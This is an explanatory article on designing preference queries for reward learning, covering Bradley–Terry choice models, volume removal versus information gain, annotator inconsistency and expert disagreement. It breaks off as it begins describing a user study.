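# Designing questions that people can answer: ease and informativeness in learning from human preferences

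## What is a preference query, and what makes it informative or answerable?

Learning from human preferences is a way to train a robot, a game-playing program or a language model when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. A person sees two or more options and picks the one they prefer, and a learning algorithm infers what the person values from many such choices. Each request to choose is a preference query. The options may be short clips of a robot, drives by a simulated car, or two answers from a language model. Because people's time is scarce, much of the research is about which queries to ask them.

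*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that picks up plates and has to learn how fast its owner would like it to move. At the start, every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. The robot could ask whether the owner would rather see it reach for a plate at 4.9 or at 5.1 m/s. "Slower" would rule out the upper half of the range and "faster" the lower half, and in theory no question with two answers can be more informative. But nobody can see the difference between the two reaches, so the owner guesses, and the robot's software treats the guess as a preference.

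### The feedback loop

A query is one step in a cycle. In Bıyık and colleagues' version, the robot starts with a probability distribution over what the person might want. It shows the person a set of trajectories (recorded courses of behaviour), and the person picks one. The software then raises the probability of every hypothesis that made this pick likely and lowers the rest. The robot uses the new distribution to choose the next query. Finding the best sequence of questions in advance is computationally intractable in general, so the robot picks the question that looks best at each step.

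Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the cycle up to Atari games and simulated robots with large neural networks. They ran three processes side by side:

1. The program being trained acts in its environment and adjusts its behaviour towards whatever the current reward model scores highly. The reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour according to what the person seems to want.
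2. Software cuts segments of one to two seconds from the recordings and sends them in pairs to a person.
3. A training algorithm refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and an experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they gathered them all at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the task. On Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played the same rally over and over.

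The selection rule is the criterion for choosing which pairs the person sees. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

### From values to answers

To learn anything from a choice, the system needs a choice model, a formula for how likely each answer is given what the person values. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. If a person puts the value $r_A$ on option A and $r_B$ on option B, then

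$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows they more reliably pick the option they value more. Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The formula depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in value between the two options, so doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every value, and a figure for $\beta$ means little until someone has fixed the scale of the values. To fit a reward model, the algorithm adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible under the formula.

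Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plate robot's owner has an ideal speed of 3 m/s, that a reach loses one unit of value for each metre per second away from that ideal, and that $\beta = 1$. A reach at 4.9 m/s is then worth −1.9 and a reach at 5.1 m/s is worth −2.1. The gap is 0.2, so the formula gives a 55% chance that the owner picks the slower reach, barely above chance. If the choice is between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s instead, the values are −0.5 and −4.5, the gap is 4, and the owner picks the slower reach 98% of the time. Both questions split the range of candidate speeds at 5 m/s.

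The formula describes real people only roughly. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance of a mistake falls toward zero as the gap widens, but Christiano and colleagues reasoned that raters slip at some constant rate however obvious the answer is. They assumed a 10% chance that any response is random, which would lower the 98% above to 93%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2025) points out that some error can even be useful, because how often a person makes the "wrong" pick shows how far apart they consider the two options, while the choices of someone who never errs show only the order.

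### Measuring what an answer is worth

Researchers measure a learner's uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, while a toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits. Eight equally likely possibilities have three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to single one out. The information gain of a query is the expected drop in the learner's entropy, which is the entropy before the question minus the entropy left afterwards, averaged over the answers the person might give.

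If the plate robot's owner always picked the speed they valued more, each of the two questions above would be worth exactly one bit. With $\beta = 1$, their values differ by a factor of about a hundred. Suppose the robot's software knows the choice model but not the ideal speed. If the owner answers "slower" to the question about 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, the probability that the ideal lies below 5 m/s rises from 50% to 55%. The same answer to the question about 2.5 and 7.5 m/s raises it to 93%. The expected gains are about 0.007 bits for the first question and 0.74 bits for the second.

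A query can be informative in two senses: assuming the person answers it correctly, or given how this person is likely to answer. A selection rule based on the first sense would accept a comparison of 4.9 and 5.1 m/s. A rule based on the second depends on its choice model, and the model in the example is crude. It attributes all hesitation to closeness in value and ignores whether the person can see the difference. If the same owner has a $\beta$ of 50, the formula predicts a confident, correct answer even though the two speeds look identical.

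### Four ways a query can fail the person

Two terms, answerability and intuitiveness, help separate these difficulties, though neither has a standard definition in this literature. Bıyık and colleagues refer to "easy" questions, Kaufmann and colleagues to "query simplicity", and *Comparing Comparisons*, a 2024 conference paper, to "easiness" and cognitive load. Here, answerability means how reliably a person can give an answer that reflects their own preference. Intuitiveness means how readily a person understands, without training, what is on the screen and what the question is. The plate question is perfectly intuitive but hardly answerable. A query can also be answerable without being intuitive, as when someone with some practice reliably judges clips that would baffle a newcomer.

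The simplest failure is that the options look the same. The owner may well prefer one of the two speeds but be unable to see which is which. Bıyık and colleagues tested for this in their user study, where 15 people judged simulations and 12 judged a real robot arm on wheels. After each query, participants rated how easy the choice had been on a seven-point scale and separately answered yes or no to whether they could tell the options apart. When people can't tell the options apart, the remedy is to show a bigger difference or show the same one more clearly.

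Options can also look different and still be equally good to the person. If one reach for the plate is quicker and the other stays further from a wine glass, an owner who cares about both speed and the glass may like them equally. Replaying the clips in slow motion won't help, because the owner already sees how they differ. Their indifference is information about what they want, and a query that forces a choice loses that information.

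A third kind of failure occurs when the display doesn't show people what they need to judge. Christiano and colleagues had contractors play the game for five minutes before judging any Atari clips, because short clips often don't reveal what a game is about. For a task where a cart balances a pole, they warned contractors that the pole would be off screen in many clips and told them to answer "can't tell" in those cases. (If the pole had fallen over in both clips, contractors were to expect a tie.) Confusing clips may have greatly hindered learning in one game, Qbert. The program learned it slowly but well from simulated answers, which a script computed from the true score, but never got past the first level with human answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short Qbert clips are confusing and hard to evaluate. This explanation is a guess, as they also list inconsistency between contractors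 and an uneven pace of labelling among the possible reasons why human answers did worse across the Atari games.

Finally, a person may understand the options but lack the knowledge or settled opinion needed to choose between them. Someone without medical training can read two answers about drug interactions and be unable to tell which is true. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work on language models in which people favoured assertive answers over factual ones, since checking facts takes outside help. Their survey also draws on psychological research finding that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the way a question is asked partly shapes the answer.

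Robotics experiments tend to avoid this last problem by design. Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the relevant features in plain language before the first query, to keep each person's answers consistent. Christiano and colleagues went further and told contractors what to prefer. For a simulated hopping robot, contractors were to judge the clips by movement to the right, and by height only if the two were roughly tied. This makes sense for testing an algorithm, but it doesn't show how well the same people would have answered a question about their own wishes.

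The Bradley–Terry model doesn't distinguish between these failures. It correctly gives each of two equally good options a 50% chance of being chosen, and it gives two nearly identical speeds close to even chances. But when a clip is confusing or the reader can't check a technical claim, the options may differ greatly in value, and the model then predicts a reliable answer where the person can only guess. A selection rule built on the model can avoid the first two failures to some extent, but it can't predict the other two unless someone adds a way to do so. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the accuracy of their model of the human limits their approach.

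### Which criteria researchers use

The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues gives a picture of how much weight the field puts on any of this. They sort the considerations behind selection rules into six factors:

- uncertainty, meaning how widely the plausible reward models still disagree;
- on-policy data, meaning whether the options resemble what the system does now, since comparisons of behaviour it will never show again are a waste;
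- query simplicity, meaning how easily a person can answer;
- trajectory quality, because early in training a person may otherwise have to compare a terrible attempt with an irrelevant one;
- query diversity, which keeps near-duplicates out of a batch;
- query cost, meaning the time the computer needs to produce a question while the person waits.

The last of these refers to computing time and doesn't include the effort of answering. Nearly all of the roughly twenty methods in the survey's table use some measure of uncertainty. Two are marked for simplicity. One, by Racca and colleagues (2019), takes account of how similar consecutive questions are. The other is *Asking Easy Questions*, where ease is a by-product of maximising information gain under the choice model, with no separate term for it. Trajectory quality takes the person into account indirectly, since good behaviour tends to make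 questions more natural.

Choosing queries by uncertainty isn't reliably better than choosing them at random, and there is no proof that easier questions would fix this. Kaufmann and colleagues find that uncertainty-based rules often beat random selection in experiments, that random selection sometimes does about as well, and that nobody yet knows which rule suits which task. Christiano and colleagues reported that picking the pairs with the most disagreement made learning worse on some of their tasks, which they attributed to their crude uncertainty estimate. These tests used simulated answers, so hard questions and tired raters can't have been the cause.

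More recent rules have mostly refined the same ingredients. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the survey, selects queries that are diverse, uncertain and on-policy. It tests whether the method withstands irrational answers, but does not make the questions easier. For language models, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes a rule that picks a promising response and then a rival for it. In one of its two modes, the rule picks the rival from the other strong candidates, and two strong answers to the same prompt may well be the hardest for a reader to tell apart.

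*Comparing Comparisons* is an exception because its selection scheme explicitly trades informativeness against easiness. It shows a person two pairs of trajectories, asks which pair is easier to compare, and then asks for a preference on that pair only. The algorithm also uses the person's judgement of difficulty as evidence of how strong the preference is.

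## Why do people answer some comparisons unreliably?

An answer is unreliable if the same person would give a different one on another day, or after a change to the question that shouldn't matter. The harm depends on whether the errors lean in one direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each answer has a 60% chance of naming the option people really value more. If the errors are random and independent, the majority of 25 answers is right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 answers about 98% of the time. Now suppose that something like an option's place on the screen pulls people toward the worse option, so that each answer is right only 40% of the time. The majority of 25 answers is then right 15% of the time and the majority of 101 only 2% of the time, so collecting more answers makes the learner more confident in the wrong option.

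In the Bradley–Terry formula, random error shows up as a low $\beta$. Systematic error acts like an extra term $b$ in favour of one option:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B + b)}}$$

If option B gets an undeserved advantage, $b$ is negative. Once $b$ outweighs the gap in value, most people pick B even though they value A more. A learner that uses the formula without $b$ will mistake the effect of this advantage for a preference.

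### Small differences and short memories

According to Weber's law, the smallest change that people notice in a weight or a brightness is roughly a fixed fraction of the starting amount. If the same holds for the plate robot's speed, 4.9 and 5.1 m/s are hard to tell apart because they differ by only 4%. Speeds of 0.4 and 0.6 m/s also differ by 0.2 m/s, but the second is 50% faster, so the owner would probably notice the difference. The choice model predicts the same error rate for both pairs.

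People who see no difference between options still pick one, and their picks may follow a pattern. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, in which participants compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. No participant mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences they thought they had noticed. Software can turn this systematic error into a random one by showing each option in each position equally often.

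Memory also limits how reliably people can compare. When two clips play one after the other, or two texts are too long to take in at a glance, people compare what is in front of them with what they remember of the other. Clips of one or two seconds, like those Christiano and colleagues used, leave little to remember.

Wu's own experiment suggests that people may remember little of a comparison. Fifty participants recruited online each read 20 pairs of responses from a language model and chose the better one in each pair. For half of the pairs, a new page then showed the chosen response alone and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The swapped answer wrongly called Lucifer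 itself a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

Participants who did not object when their chosen response was swapped may have forgotten their choice, although the new page appeared within a second of it. They may also have had no real preference to begin with, or noticed the swap and not bothered to object. Some gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally picked, and nine people who had objected to none of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

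### Conflict between attributes

Choosing between a fast reach and a safe one is harder than choosing between two speeds, because the person has to decide how much speed a bit of safety is worth. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, use phone plans as an example. A plan at \$11 a month plus \$3.45 per gigabyte is better for nearly everyone than one at \$10.95 plus \$4.45. A plan at \$32 plus \$1.60 beats the \$10.95 plan only for people who use more than about 7.4 gigabytes a month, which takes some arithmetic to work out.

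In Shubatt and Yang's model, how easily a person can compare options $x$ and $y$ depends on the ratio

$$\frac{|v_x - v_y|}{d(x,y)}$$

where the numerator is the gap in overall value and $d$ measures how much the options differ, attribute by attribute. To see what this does, let $d$ simply add up the differences. If one reach is a unit better on speed than another and equally safe, the gap is 1, the total difference is 1, and the ratio is 1, the highest it can be. If it is four units better on speed and three units worse on safety, the gap is still 1 but the total difference is 7, so the ratio drops to 1/7. With $\beta = 1$, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the better reach will win 73% of the time in both cases.

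Shubatt and Yang tested their measures on large sets of choices between two lotteries, two payments at different dates, or two goods whose worth to the participant the experimenters had set in advance. When people saw the same problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves if it had one of the hardest trade-offs than if it had one of the easiest. The measures also predicted how long people took to respond, how unsure they felt, and how often they chose wrongly according to a benchmark. The closeness of the two options in overall value couldn't fully explain these results.

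The model predicts that trade-offs make choices between two options noisy but not biased, and that they systematically distort choices among three or more. In the decoy effect, for example, adding an option that is clearly worse than A but hard to compare with B makes people choose A more often. If this carries over to preference queries, showing people more clips at once could replace some random error with systematic error. Avoiding trade-offs altogether wouldn't help either, since a robot can't learn how its owner weighs speed against safety from questions that never involve a trade-off between them.

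### Complex questions, long surveys and shortcuts

Economists found these problems in stated-choice surveys, where people choose between hypothetical products or policies. A respondent might see three nature reserves that differ in entrance fee, distance and wildlife, and say which one they would visit. In *Designing choice sets for stated preference methods*, DeShazo and Fermo (2002) studied how the complexity of such questions affects consistency, in the context of nature reserves and tourism in Guatemala and Costa Rica. Studies in this field usually find that complexity makes answers noisier, and that people answer less consistently when a questionnaire is designed to get the most information from each answer.

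To measure the effect, researchers let $\beta$ depend on the survey. A simple version is

$$\beta = e^{\,c_0 + c_1 O + c_2 Q}$$

where $O$ is the number of options per question and $Q$ the number of questions. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, wrote questionnaires that varied both numbers and fitted a model of this type, which lets them separate the two effects. A negative $c_1$ would mean that extra options make people less consistent, and a negative $c_2$ would be a sign of fatigue.

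Evidence on fatigue is mixed. Some surveys show answers getting noisier towards the end, while others show no clear decline. People also get better at a task with practice, which can hide the effect of fatigue. Even the surveys that show no clear decline are weak evidence about preference learning, because they typically ask only a dozen or two questions, while someone working for five hours at the pace Christiano and colleagues reported would answer several thousand.

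People may also respond to complexity by changing how they choose. *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection* notes that psychologists and marketing researchers have long reported this, but that most choice models still assume a tireless person who weighs all the information. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) describes a stronger view, held by some psychologists, that people have only imprecise preferences and make up simple rules in response to how the options look. The number of options and attributes is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a choice feels. The survey in *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* asked respondents directly how difficult each choice was.

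Shortcuts can make people's answers consistent but wrong. Suppose the plate robot's clips differ in speed, height, path and distance from the wine glass, and the owner looks only at speed. Their answers will be very consistent, and they may give the same ones a week later. But the learner will wrongly infer that the owner doesn't care about the glass.

### Answers without an opinion

People also sometimes answer unreliably because they have no preference to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace this idea to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers correlated so weakly that many respondents seemed to have no stable view. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes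 sharply when a survey includes "I don't know" as an option.

In other cases people do form a preference, but only while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. They may respond differently to a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate. They may also choose option A over option B and then rate B higher. Their answers reflect considerations they care about, but a different wording might have brought up different ones.

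Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to the people who judge language models' output, known as annotators. They propose a spectrum from answers with no information about a person's values to answers with a lot, and divide it into four categories:

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | Large swings on repeated, trivial items | Exclude or give less weight |
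| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot | Answers change with the wording | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or careless reading | High scores for obvious failures | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Answers mostly hold across times and wordings | Train on it |

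To place an answer on the spectrum, they suggest checking whether a person repeats it later, gives it again when the question is reworded, keeps it when the options are swapped, and takes a similar position on related items. For 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items adds only \$250 to a \$5,000 bill. But two guesses on a two-way choice agree half the time by luck, so someone who repeats 90% of their answers may have guessed on 20% of the questions. None of the checks catches a person who consistently understands "helpful" as "informative" when the researchers meant something else.

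Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system, with an emphasis on borderline cases. In each dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By this count, 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted, since a much larger pool in their appendix gives 55%. Both analyses used ratings, so the results don't carry over directly to pairwise choices.

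In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. The classifications are interpretations, based partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, which helps explain why they classified every inconsistency about a greeting as a non-attitude. The 44 cases also don't show how common non-attitudes are overall, because they include only people who contradicted themselves.

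PluriHarms has no repeated items, so the effect of wording was tested on seven pairs of similar requests. A single researcher judged that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. On these three, 17% of the responses differed by more than 30 points between versions. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. But the average rating also fell by 15 points between those two versions, so some people may reasonably have read the second as less dangerous.

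Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random groups of that person's ratings. People with less variation rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. More inconsistent annotators therefore seem to be more lenient, and noise that skews in one direction won't average out when annotators vote. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

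This number is hard to reconcile with the appendix. There, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request and used a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from the full pool, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 18.7% of requests, which may be where the published figure comes from, but the second count doesn't measure the effect of removing inconsistent annotators.

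The measure is also flawed because it never compares two answers to the same question. Someone who rates mild and severe requests about child harm very differently will count as inconsistent, because their ratings vary a lot within that theme. A person who gives every request 100 will count as consistent, though they may be judging less carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering by this measure gives better reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so recruiters can't easily screen for it.

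### Does expertise solve the problem?

If people answer badly because they lack knowledge or settled views, experts should do better. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested a related but different question, whether experts agree with one another. After a 90-minute session practising with the rating scales together, three psychiatrists rated 360 language-model responses to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including empathy and potential harm.

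The psychiatrists agreed poorly on every criterion. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses. The correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by a common guideline anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least on responses about ADHD.

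Little of this looks like random error. The criterion on whether a response made the limits of an AI system clear had the lowest score. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, it emerged that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only when the response explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, while the colleague was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy. Both applied a clear standard, so more ratings from the same two people would only confirm that their standards differ. Averaging a 2 and a 4 would produce a score that neither would give.

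Pairwise comparisons would remove some of this disagreement, because a psychiatrist who scores everything a point lower than a colleague still ranks the same response first. But if one response is warm and practical and another is cold but states that it comes from an AI, two psychiatrists may well choose differently without either being mistaken. The study can't show whether experts contradict themselves less than other people, because each psychiatrist rated each response only once. With three participants, it also can't show how common such differences are among psychiatrists.

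### What the errors do to a reward model

Averaging repeated answers can reduce random error, but many preference datasets have only one answer per pair, so reward models are trained on the mistakes too. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons of language-model responses after reversing some of the answers at random. Reversing about 16% of the answers halved a small model's average score gap between preferred and rejected responses, and reversing about 33% did the same for a larger model. The standard measure of accuracy, how often a model agrees with human choices that weren't in its training data, changed only slightly, falling by less than one percentage point when Wu reversed 10% of the answers.

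Wu then reversed 30% of the answers, choosing which ones by score gap. Reversing the pairs with the widest gaps left most of the signal intact, while reversing those with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. Wu takes this as evidence that mistakes on close calls do the most harm. The test is harsher than real life, though, because it made the answers to all the closest pairs wrong, while people who can't tell two responses apart and guess would get about half right. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when something consistently pushes people toward the wrong answer on close pairs than of what happens when they guess.

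## Why does asking where the learner is least certain produce hard questions?

A learner may be unable to predict an answer because it has too little information about what the person wants, or because the person has no clear favourite and would choose almost at random. The answer teaches the learner much only in the first case. A rule that selects the question with the least predictable answer can't distinguish the two cases. Pairs that people choose between almost at random are also the easiest to find, since any two clips that look alike will do.

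### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) introduced an influential rule of this kind in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They wanted a simulated car to learn how a person would like it to drive among other vehicles. People often can't demonstrate such behaviour or put a number on how good it is, so the researchers asked them to compare two drives. Their software generated the drives, within the limits of what the car could physically do, and designed each comparison to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible.

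In the version that Bıyık and colleagues later analysed, a few numbers, called features, describe each trajectory $\xi$. For the car they are its distance from the centre of the lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from the other car. The value of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features:

$$R(\xi) = \omega_1 \Phi_1(\xi) + \omega_2 \Phi_2(\xi) + \dots + \omega_d \Phi_d(\xi)$$

The features $\Phi$ are known, so learning what a person wants means learning the weights $\omega$. The software keeps a sample of $M$ candidate sets of weights, each with an equal share of the probability. After the person answers a question, it multiplies each candidate's share by the probability of that answer under that candidate's weights. If the answer had a 10% probability under a candidate, that candidate keeps one tenth of its share. The shares now add up to less than one, and the missing part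 is the volume removed.

The software has to estimate this loss before it asks the question. For a query $Q$, let $p_q$ be the chance of answer $q$, averaged over all the candidates:

$$p_q = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{\omega} P(q \mid Q, \omega)$$

If the person gives answer $q$, the remaining shares add up to $p_q$, so the volume removed is $1 - p_q$. But $p_q$ is also the learner's forecast of how likely that answer is. The expected volume removed is therefore

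$$\sum_q p_q (1 - p_q) = 1 - \sum_q p_q^2$$

and the best query is the one with the smallest sum of squared forecasts. With two options, the sum is smallest when the forecast is 50/50. Volume removal thus amounts to asking the question whose answer the learner is least able to predict.

Sadigh and colleagues gave a bound on the number of questions their method needs. In the driving task, it learned faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't compose their own drives. The researchers then tried it with real people.

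### Why two identical clips get the top score

Bıyık and colleagues proved that no query scores higher under this rule than one in which every option is the same trajectory.

1. The person has to pick one of the $K$ options, so the forecasts $p_q$ add up to 1.
2. A sum of squares can't be negative, so $\sum_q (p_q - 1/K)^2 \geq 0$. Multiplying this out gives $\sum_q p_q^2 - 2/K + 1/K \geq 0$, and hence $\sum_q p_q^2 \geq 1/K$. The expected volume removed can therefore never exceed $1 - 1/K$, and it reaches this ceiling only if every forecast is exactly $1/K$.
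3. If all $K$ trajectories are the same, they have the same value under any set of weights. The choice model then gives each option a chance of $1/K$ under every candidate, so every forecast is $1/K$ and the query reaches the ceiling.

The highest score volume removal can give a pair is one half, and comparing a clip with itself reaches it. Whichever clip the person picks, every candidate loses half of its share, so half the volume disappears. Before the next question, the software rescales the shares to add up to one, which returns each candidate to its original share. Volume removal measures the loss before rescaling, so it counts this uniform shrinkage as progress.

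(The proof printed in the 2019 paper squares each candidate's probabilities first and averages afterwards. Identical trajectories come out on top that way too. However, a question that cleanly separates the candidates would then score close to zero, although the same paper treats such a question as another perfect solution. Squaring the averages, as above, fits both claims.)

Every query with a 50/50 forecast reaches the ceiling, including pairs of identical clips and some excellent questions. Both questions to the plate robot's owner have a 50/50 forecast, so the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s scores as high as the far more informative choice between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s.

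The rule can still look sensible. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives an equivalent version for pairs, in which the software picks the question whose less helpful answer removes the most volume. A 50/50 question is guaranteed to remove half the volume whatever the person says, like a good question in a guessing game. This guarantee is useful if the answer depends only on what the person wants, but if the answer is partly random, some of the volume is removed by chance.

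Volume removal nevertheless worked in earlier experiments, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding the optimal query. The software usually settles on a query that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The learner may learn more from these queries than from the optimal one, so a better search algorithm could have made the questions worse.

### Subtracting the person's own uncertainty

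Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing queries by information gain instead. They cite work from 1992 on selecting data this way and a 2011 paper that had already applied the method to preferences. Their contribution was to show that information gain favours questions people find easy.

A fall in the learner's entropy doesn't obviously have anything to do with how hard a question is for the person. The connection comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. For any candidate $\omega$ and answer $q$,

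$$\frac{P(\omega \mid q)}{P(\omega)} = \frac{P(q \mid \omega)}{P(q)}$$

Take the base-2 logarithm of both sides, and average over all combinations of candidate and answer according to how likely they are. On the left, this gives the entropy of the weights before the question minus their expected entropy after it, which is the information gain. On the right, the same step gives the entropy of the answer minus the expected entropy of the answer for someone whose weights the learner already knows. So

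$$H(\omega) - \mathbb{E}_q[H(\omega \mid q)] = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_\omega[H(q \mid \omega)]$$

The term $H(q)$ is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. Volume removal selects queries where this is high. $\mathbb{E}_\omega[H(q \mid \omega)]$ is the person's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the learner knew exactly what the person wanted. A query scores well if the learner can't predict the answer but the person would answer confidently, whatever their preferences are.

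Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plate robot's owner cares either only about speed or only about the distance from the wine glass, and that the learner considers these two hypotheses equally likely. The robot could ask any of the following questions:

| Clip A against clip B | Chance of A if the owner wants speed | Chance of A if the owner wants safety | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Owner's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Expected volume removed |
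|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Slightly faster against slightly safer | 60% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Much faster against much safer | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Much faster against slightly safer | 95% | 30% | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Faster and safer against slower and riskier | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.18 |

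Volume removal scores the first three questions equally, because the learner's forecast is 50/50 for all of them. It also ranks the choice between a slightly faster and a slightly safer clip above the choice between a much faster and a slightly safer one, although the second choice gives about thirteen times as many bits. The question in the last row is the second easiest for the owner, after the 95/5 one, but it is useless because someone who wants speed and someone who wants safety would both pick clip A. Information gain scores it zero, so it rewards ease only where the answer also separates the hypotheses.

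If the owner never made a mistake and never felt torn, their own uncertainty would be zero, and a question's information gain would equal the learner's uncertainty. For pairs, volume removal would then rank questions in the same order. The rule would work for such an owner, but it goes wrong with real people because it assumes the next answer can resolve all unpredictability.

Switching to information gain adds little computing time. Both rules use the chance of each answer under each candidate, and their computation grows in the same way with the number of candidates.

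Choosing questions by information gain doesn't make every question easy, though. The choice between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s was easy for most owners when the ideal speed could lie anywhere from 0 to 10. Suppose the learner has since narrowed the ideal to between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s. For an owner whose ideal is 4.5, the two speeds are worth −2 and −3, so with $\beta = 1$ even this owner picks the better one only 73% of the time, and an owner whose ideal is closer to 5 does worse. Similarly, with weighted features, if two candidate sets of weights predict opposite answers, the difference between them limits the gap in value between the trajectories under either one. As the remaining candidates become more alike, the questions that still separate them become harder to answer, unless the robot can show increasingly extreme behaviour.

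### The simulations

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks. The first was an abstract system with six numbers for its state and three for its controls, and the second was the driving task. In the third, a robot tossed a capsule-shaped object towards baskets, and people could differ over how far and how high the object should fly, how often it should flip, and how close to a basket it should land. In the fourth, a Fetch robot's arm had to reach a target among obstacles.

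For each task, the researchers drew 100 random sets of weights and used each to simulate a person who answered according to the choice model. The software picked its queries from 500,000 pairs of randomly generated trajectories. After each answer, the researchers measured the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and the learner's candidates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. On all four tasks, this average rose faster when the software chose queries by information gain, whether or not the simulated people could also answer "about equal". It also rose faster when the researchers let the software compose trajectories freely, which they tested on three of the tasks.

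The researchers also counted wrong answers, where the simulated person picked the option that was worse by their own weights. Information gain led to far fewer of these than volume removal, especially among the early questions, when the candidates still differ a lot and easy questions can separate them. But it did only slightly better than picking pairs at random. Most of the difference in ease therefore came from volume removal selecting hard questions, and a designer who only wanted fewer mistakes could get most of the benefit by choosing questions at random. The advantage of information gain over random selection must come mainly from more informative answers.

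The simulated people chose their answers using the same formula that the software used to predict those answers. This is a fair check of the mathematics, but it can't show whether the formula identifies the questions that real people find easy.

### The study with people

Bıyık and colleagues tested this in their user study, with the driving and tossing simulations and a real Fetch robot. In each experiment, every participant answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain. The questions came in random order, and participants didn't know which method had chosen each one.

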